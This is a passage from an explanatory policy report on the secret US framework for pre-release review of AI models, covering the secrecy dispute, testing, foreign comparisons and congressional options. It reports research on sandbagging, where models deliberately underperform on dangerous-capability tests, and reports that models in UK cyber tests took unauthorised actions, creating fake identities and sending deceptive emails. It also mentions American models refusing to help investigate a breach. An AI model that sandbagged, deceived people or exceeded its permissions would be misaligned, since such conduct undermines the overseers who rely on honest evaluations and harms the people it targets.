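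The large companies also gained less from reading the final version than critics suggest, because they had to rely on memory and still found its definitions unclear a month later, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Their bigger advantage came earlier, when they sent back edits to a draft. A developer in that position could steer the rules towards things it already does, though nobody has shown that one did. To check, an outsider would need the final text and also the draft and edits, which Protect Democracy's narrowed request does not cover.

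The Next Web suggested that officials could resolve most of the competition complaint by briefing open-source developers. That would be fairer to companies, but it would not help researchers, journalists or voters.

### Checking for favouritism

Conner imagined officials making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. He also imagined a president holding back one developer's model and approving a rival's because his family had invested in the rival. He argued that nobody outside the government could tell if something like this happened.

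The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar argument and observed that secrecy hurts the administration too. People can suspect cronyism whether officials clear a model or stop one, as they did with Anthropic's, and officials who had acted fairly would have no public standard to point to.

The government could reply that inspectors general and congressional committees, which routinely examine classified programmes, can check for favouritism without publishing anything. But no press account describes such a check on the framework, and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it.

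Publishing the seven pages would only slightly help outsiders detect favouritism. They would need to know the criteria, who was accepted and who was turned away. The framework may contain the criteria, and the messages to the labs name the organisations that officials accepted. Protect Democracy dropped companies that officials had only considered from its request, so even a complete win might not reveal who was turned away.

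### Testing the testers

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Cato argued that an official evaluation exists only to give people a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, and that a secret one therefore achieves nothing. It also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had passed its model.

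Reed Albergotti of Semafor argued that the framework is really about "giving the US government a head start on what's coming", and that few people expect anyone to certify a model as safe. The June order supports his view, since its stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cyber defences. If he is right, the reviews produce no public verdict for outsiders to check. But officials have blurred the distinction between reviewing a model and approving it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of working to "approve" Fable 5, and customers could easily take a reviewed model for an approved one.

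Jake Taylor proposed a compromise between public and classified testing. He established CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and now runs Axiomatic AI, which might benefit from more demand for verification. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) asked CAISI to publish standardised tests alongside the classified ones, beginning with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing synthetic media to its source.

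Taylor compared AI with chip-making, where a manufacturer that measures the wafer after every step, rather than testing only the finished one, learns which step went wrong in time to fix it. He therefore wants government engineers to work alongside developers, which his own team lacked the money and access to do. Federal agencies could then ask suppliers for evidence from the public tests. They already buy cryptographic products this way, under a validation programme that has run since 1995.

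Taylor also answered the objection that adversaries could use a published test to learn what to evade. He wrote that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public, and that people trust the newest ones because the government developed them in the open. The comparison only partly holds, because a cipher can be public as long as its key stays secret. A test has no key, and a model may learn the answers to published questions during training. CAISI could avoid this by publishing its methods and keeping some of the questions private.

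His proposal would not require the White House to release any of the seven pages. Taylor called the classified cyber benchmark "a good first step".

### Writing laws without seeing the rules

The coalition told Trump that Congress needs the framework because lawmakers are considering rules of their own. Some of the missing information is basic. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

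Congress could read the text in private, as it does with many intelligence documents. That is a reasonable answer for federal lawmakers, but it would not help state legislators such as Josh Becker, who told the court about the same problem in California. States have no practical way to make a federal agency hand over its files.

The five senators also argued that if customers and allies cannot predict when Washington will restrict an American model, they may choose a Chinese one. They wrote that a Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the June shutdown, and that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate its breach because American ones refused to help. The shutdown came from export controls, which publishing the framework would leave in place, and the refusals came from developers' own safeguards, so neither example is about the framework.

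### The case for secrecy

Officials have said very little in public about why they won't publish the framework. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked in August, and the October letter and index cite national security but give the public few details. Any account of the case for secrecy therefore has to rely on officials' remarks about related subjects and on what specialists know about testing.

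#### Gaming the tests

A developer that knows the exact score at which the framework starts to cover a model can aim just below it. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that this is technically feasible. They got leading models to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. The Next Web pointed out that adversaries could also learn from publication what reviewers check and what they miss. If reviewers tested for attacks on web browsers but not on power stations, a criminal who read the rules would know that a model's ability to attack power stations had not been examined.

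These are good reasons to hide the threshold and the tests, and Cato accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker. But the June order puts both in a separate classified process, so the framework may contain little or nothing about them. The same reasons would not justify hiding who conducts a review or how long it lasts. A developer that wants to avoid a voluntary review can also decline it, which is simpler than manipulating its scores.

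#### Protecting the partners

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that governments were "buying time" to secure their systems and had to keep AI away from adversaries, according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. Publishing the names of trusted partners would show a foreign intelligence service which organizations' employees have logins to unreleased models, and those logins would be well worth stealing. A partner may also keep a list of flaws that the model has found and nobody has fixed.

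Naming partners could endanger some more than others, which could justify withholding some names. Spies already target Microsoft and JPMorganChase, which Anthropic named as early users in April, but they might overlook a small water company if it weren't named. The agencies listed the messages that contain the names separately from the framework, so this concern would justify removing at most a list of partners from the framework's seven pages. It would not justify removing a general criterion, such as operating critical infrastructure, because that doesn't identify any partner.

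#### Candour between companies and officials

A developer that discovers something alarming in an unreleased model should tell the government quickly, but its lawyers may advise it to say less if a competitor or reporter could read the message. Cairncross said in August that he wanted a structure "that enables information sharing between industry and government", according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

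Americans for Responsible Innovation drew a comparison with banking in August, when it argued that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation. American bank regulators keep their reports on individual banks confidential but publish the manuals that their examiners follow. Under the same approach, the government would keep AI developers' disclosures secret and publish the rules of the review. The need for developers to be candid could justify removing any confidential company information that officials copied into the framework, but not withholding the rest.

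#### Room to change the rules

Cairncross also said in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. He was arguing against binding regulation, not publication, but a published text could create a similar problem if companies treated it as a promise and objected to every change. Albergotti thought critics were wrong to imagine that a finished system was being kept secret, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared today's AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which flew for decades before regulators and engineers made them safe.

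Officials can publish a dated version and say they expect to revise it, as the Commerce Department's standards institute regularly does with drafts. Secrecy also makes revision harder for the companies, which have to remember the old wording to notice a change. A need for flexibility might have justified a few weeks' delay in August, but it was a poor reason to withhold any of the seven pages by the time the agencies refused in late October, about three months after the date on the document.

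#### How the government may use a model

The June order calls for rules on how the government may use a model during the 30 days. Albergotti argued that a head start could be valuable for offensive as well as defensive cyber operations. If a provision in the framework allowed the NSA to use an unreleased model to look for flaws in foreign systems, publishing it could reveal an intelligence method, and secrecy would be easy to defend. Allied governments and developers' foreign customers would also have a strong interest in reading that provision. No source has reported whether the framework contains one.

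### What Europe and Britain publish

The European Union publishes its rules but keeps private much of what companies tell it. Its AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents to regulators. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act's mandatory duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter test their models for risks such as cyberattacks and report to the Commission's AI Office. The code also calls for them to publish summaries where doing so would help reduce risk.

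The European threshold also addresses the worry about gaming. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can't easily train a leading model without a lot of it, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The United States could likewise publish a simple threshold and keep a more precise one secret.

Britain's AI Security Institute is closer to the American framework because it tests models by agreement with developers and has no regulatory powers. It publishes its general approach, some of its testing software and some results, but keeps its most sensitive methods private. In August it disclosed that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, Nolan reported. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.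 The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the disclosure was partly about its own controls.

| | American framework | EU rules | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models qualify | Classified threshold | Published threshold, plus case-by-case decisions | No fixed public threshold |
| Rules of the process | Unpublished | Published in full | General approach published |
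| Companies taking part | Known mainly from the press | Official list of the code's signatories | Known mainly from announcements |
| Findings about models | None published under the framework | Confidential reports, with some public summaries | Some published |

OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable also list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI may have found some and kept them private.

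The United States has published such work before. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor and the British institute published a joint report on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report covered the model's cyber abilities.

### What Congress could do from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their committees will not need the lawsuit to succeed, because under FOIA, the exemptions are "not authority to withhold information from Congress".

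A congressional committee could subpoena the framework and the messages about trusted partners. It could also demand records that Protect Democracy's suit can't reach, such as the companies' edits to the draft or a legal memo held by the NSA. Most House committee chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while many Senate committees need a vote or the minority's agreement. Members of Congress don't need security clearances to read classified material, although their staff do. Conner has urged the next Congress to make hearings a top priority if the current one won't hold them.

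The administration could refuse a congressional committee's request for the framework by claiming executive privilege, and the committee would struggle to overcome that quickly. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute an official for contempt of Congress. The committee could also go to court, but that is slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Committees therefore usually bargain. Officials would find it awkward to deny lawmakers a seven-page document that the administration had shown to Meta and Nvidia, so they seem likely to offer to let members read it in private.

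Private access would help Congress write laws, but the public still wouldn't see the rules. A committee could publish the text if it were unclassified. If it were classified, members who disclosed it in a legislative proceeding would have some protection, because the Constitution shields what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971, and the Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that prosecutors could not question him about it. Few members would want to test that protection over a framework for reviewing AI models.

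Congress could instead pass a law that requires publication. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required officials to review significant opinions of the secret court that oversees surveillance and release as much of them as practicable, or a summary where they could release nothing. A comparable law could order the White House to publish the framework without the threshold. The bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

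Lawmakers would have more leverage if they attached the requirement to a bill the administration needs, such as one that funds the government. They could also use the renewal of CISA 2015, at least to require publication of GOLD EAGLE's terms. If Congress extends the statute in December for only a few months, the new majority could make publication a condition of the next extension. It would lose that opportunity if Congress renewed the protections through 2035, as banks and utilities want.

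Congress could also replace the framework with a statutory system. Conner wants any such law to require the government to disclose restrictions on a model and let courts review them, and suggests that Congress might be able to override them. Federal agencies generally have to publish binding regulations, so developers would then know most of the rules without a FOIA request.
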